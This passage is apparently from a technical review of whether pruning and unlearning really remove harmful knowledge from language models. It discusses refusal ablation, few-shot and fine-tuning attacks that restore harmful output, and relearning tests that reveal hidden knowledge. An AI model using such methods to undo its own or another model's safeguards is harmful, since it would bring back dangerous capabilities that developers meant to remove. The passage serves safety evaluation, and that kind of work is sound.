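|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.021 | 0.013 |

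With four examples or fewer, the pruned Llama appears to have lost the ability completely. With 16, it does as well as the original, scoring slightly higher but by only about 1.3 standard errors. With more examples, the original keeps improving until it levels off above 0.4, while the pruned model never scores above 0.282.

The examples seem to replace only part of what pruning removed. An evaluator who stopped at four examples would have reported a near-total loss, and one who tested only with 16 would have reported no loss.

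Both pruned Qwen models score below 0.05 throughout. This is poor evidence of a deeper loss, at least for Qwen2.5-32B, because the pruned model scored 0.46 on a different set of requests after Orgad and colleagues ablated refusal. It most likely scores near zero here because it still refuses. Even the original Qwen models reached only 0.286 and 0.240 with 256 examples. Repeating the test after refusal ablation would show how much of the ability the examples restore when a Qwen model can't easily refuse.

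### Recognising and explaining harm

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruned models still understand harm. As with the refusal-ablated models, they asked the pruned models a yes-or-no question about whether a request was harmful, and separately asked them to explain the harm. The pruned models often refused even these tasks, so the researchers prefilled the start of each answer. They used neutral words for the yes-or-no question and the opening of a good answer for the explanation. The refusal rates below are from separate runs without prefilling.

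| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refuses to classify | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refuses to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

According to the paper, understanding remains largely intact. The models can still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, and their explanations are mostly good, but Llama now calls almost a third of harmless requests harmful. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of request fell from 98.5% to 84%, which understates how serious the change would be in use.

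Suppose a website screened 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The original Llama would flag 99 of the harmful messages and 18 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags would be correct. The pruned Llama would flag all 100 harmful messages but also 288 harmless ones, so only about 26% of its flags would be correct.

Llama may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but have become too ready to answer "yes". The evaluator could check this by comparing the probability of "yes" for each kind of request. If harmful requests still got higher probabilities than harmless ones, a stricter threshold would fix the problem. If the probabilities overlapped heavily, pruning would have damaged the model's ability to recognise harm.

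Qwen2.5-14B's explanations scored 1.1 points lower on a scale that spans four points, even when the model was given the opening of a good explanation. That is a noticeable drop for an ability the model is supposed to have kept.

These tests are also weak evidence of whether a model knows how to do anything harmful. Someone can explain why a request to build a bomb is dangerous without knowing how to build one. The fine-tuning results are much better evidence that detailed knowledge survived. A more direct check would be a multiple-choice test of technical facts from hazardous fields, which a model can answer without writing instructions. The benchmarks that Orgad and colleagues used for general abilities don't include one.

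### Whether pruning cuts a single step

Pruning might work by breaking one step that the model needs for every harmful answer. If so, deleting only the selected weights near that step should have the same effect as deleting all of them. Orgad and colleagues tested this for refusal and harmful generation by deleting selected weights only within a run of consecutive blocks.

They first tried each half of the model. If one half reproduced the full effect to within 0.05 on StrongREJECT, they narrowed the search within that half. If neither did, they slid a window covering half of the blocks along the model, then slid a window half as long inside any that succeeded. They counted a behaviour as localised if a quarter of the blocks or fewer were enough to reproduce the effect.

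| Model | Total blocks | Shortest run that removes refusal | Harmfulness, all selected weights pruned | Harmfulness, best half-length run pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 blocks | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 blocks | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 blocks | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The last two columns give scores for harmful-generation pruning under the combined attack. Pruning five to seven blocks removed refusal as thoroughly as pruning the whole model. For harmful generation, however, pruning even half of the blocks in either Qwen model fell well short of the effect of pruning them all. Half was enough in Llama, but pruning any eight consecutive blocks within that half left the score at 0.61 or higher, close to the unpruned model's 0.67.

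Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate that an intervention at one place can open. They found no such place for harmful generation, so the low scores after pruning probably don't come from a single broken step.

The two searches deleted very different numbers of weights, so the comparison is less even than it looks. To remove refusal, the researchers used the denser kind of pruning, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as B-TAP. If those weights are spread evenly across the model's blocks, the five to seven blocks alone lose roughly 300 to 400 times as many weights as B-TAP deletes from the whole model. Refusal is compact in that it depends on a few neighbouring blocks, but removing it there still takes many deletions.

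In their search for harmful generation, Orgad and colleagues deleted only weights they had already selected for the full model, so shorter runs of blocks also lost fewer weights. A run of eight blocks may have failed because they deleted too few of its weights. A fairer test would select new weights within each run and delete the same number each time.

The search can't distinguish lost knowledge from a lost ability to use it, since either could be spread over many blocks. A widely spread impairment also isn't necessarily durable, as thirty examples were enough to reverse most of this one.

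### Relearning facts that the training data leave out

Machine unlearning researchers have developed stricter tests of whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. In the basic test, called relearning, they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the knowledge returns. This test can mislead because the model can also learn a fact afresh from the fine-tuning data.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and testing it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

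Some newer methods do much better on this test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied several of them to Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The unedited model scored 57.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
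| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. It looked successful until relearning restored 90% of the lost accuracy. MLP Breaking trains the model to make the output of certain layers as unlike the original as possible. CIR and MCU restrict which parts of the model's representations the training changes. With all three, relearning restored only 18% of the lost accuracy.

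Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two columns, which MCU cut from 17.0 to 5.7 points. This reduction overstates the benefit, because about half of it comes from a higher score before relearning. Accuracy after relearning, which matters more to an attacker, fell by 5.6 points with MCU.

Their explanation for the difference is that a model's activations vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong directions, and relearning quickly changes them back. By their approximation, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction k after T steps is

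1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose a weak direction has a hundredth of the variance of a strong one. When relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the strong direction, it has reversed only about 3% along the weak one. MCU therefore directs unlearning towards the weak directions.

On this account, a model can resist a short relearning attack even if the knowledge is still there, because recovering it is slow. By the same formula, a hundred times as many steps would bring the weak direction to 95% too, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal along such directions largely averages out. Resistance to relearning is therefore good evidence that recovery takes a lot of training, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

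No one has yet reported running the split-fact test on a model pruned with B-TAP. The test would be a good follow-up to the 30-example result, because its design guarantees that the examples don't contain the answers, which is now only assumed.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

Even a split-fact test needs a baseline, since fine-tuning may help any model with a subject. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that represent facts as links between entities, compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, after giving both the same fine-tuning:

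leakage = accuracy of the unlearned model − accuracy of the retrained model

In that study, the retrained model also recovered some of the missing facts, so counting every recovered fact as hidden knowledge would have overstated how much was hidden. Suppose a pruned model rises from 10% to 60% after fine-tuning. If a model that never knew the facts reaches 15% after the same fine-tuning, the leakage is 45 points, and the pruned model had kept a lot of the knowledge. If that model reaches 55%, the leakage is 5 points, and most of the rise was ordinary learning.

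This comparison is needed even when the models behave identically before fine-tuning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its ability in Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only one. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The ability must therefore have survived in the bilingual model's weights, even though testing its outputs on English and Korean text would not have revealed it.

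Two studies of models' internal representations reach similar conclusions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that unlearning can suppress an answer at the output stage while earlier activations still encode it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends checking whether those activations resemble a retrained model's, because output tests alone can overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how slowly a model relearns knowledge it really lacks. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text each needed to match an ordinary model's performance in biology. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens. Models trained without biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million if the filter also removed related subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

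Shilov and colleagues' own method also needed 92 million, and like B-TAP it ends by setting weights to zero. But they reserved some weights for biology from the start of training and let text labelled as biology change only those, so zeroing them removed most of what the model had learned from that text. B-TAP has to find its weights after ordinary training, which does nothing to keep the knowledge in one place. Zeroing weights can therefore remove knowledge durably, but only if those weights contain the knowledge.

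Larger models show the same pattern. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without text about biological threats. These models strongly resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. On this evidence, the pruned Qwen2.5-32B behaves much more like a model with hidden knowledge than like one without it, because its harmfulness score rose more than tenfold after harmless fine-tuning.

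Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't show that knowledge is missing either. Kuo and colleagues trained models with SEAM or TAR to withstand harmful fine-tuning, then got harmful answers from them by refusal ablation. An evaluator therefore needs both the combined attack and a relearning test to claim that knowledge is missing.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran an open-book test that could help identify what a pruned model has lost. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer.

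An evaluator could run the same kind of test on a pruned model after refusal ablation, asking for written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. If the model did badly without the abstract and well with it, pruning would have removed facts or access to them. If it chose the right options without the abstract but wrote nonsense when asked to state the same facts in sentences, pruning would have damaged its ability to write about harmful subjects, as Orgad and colleagues believe it does.
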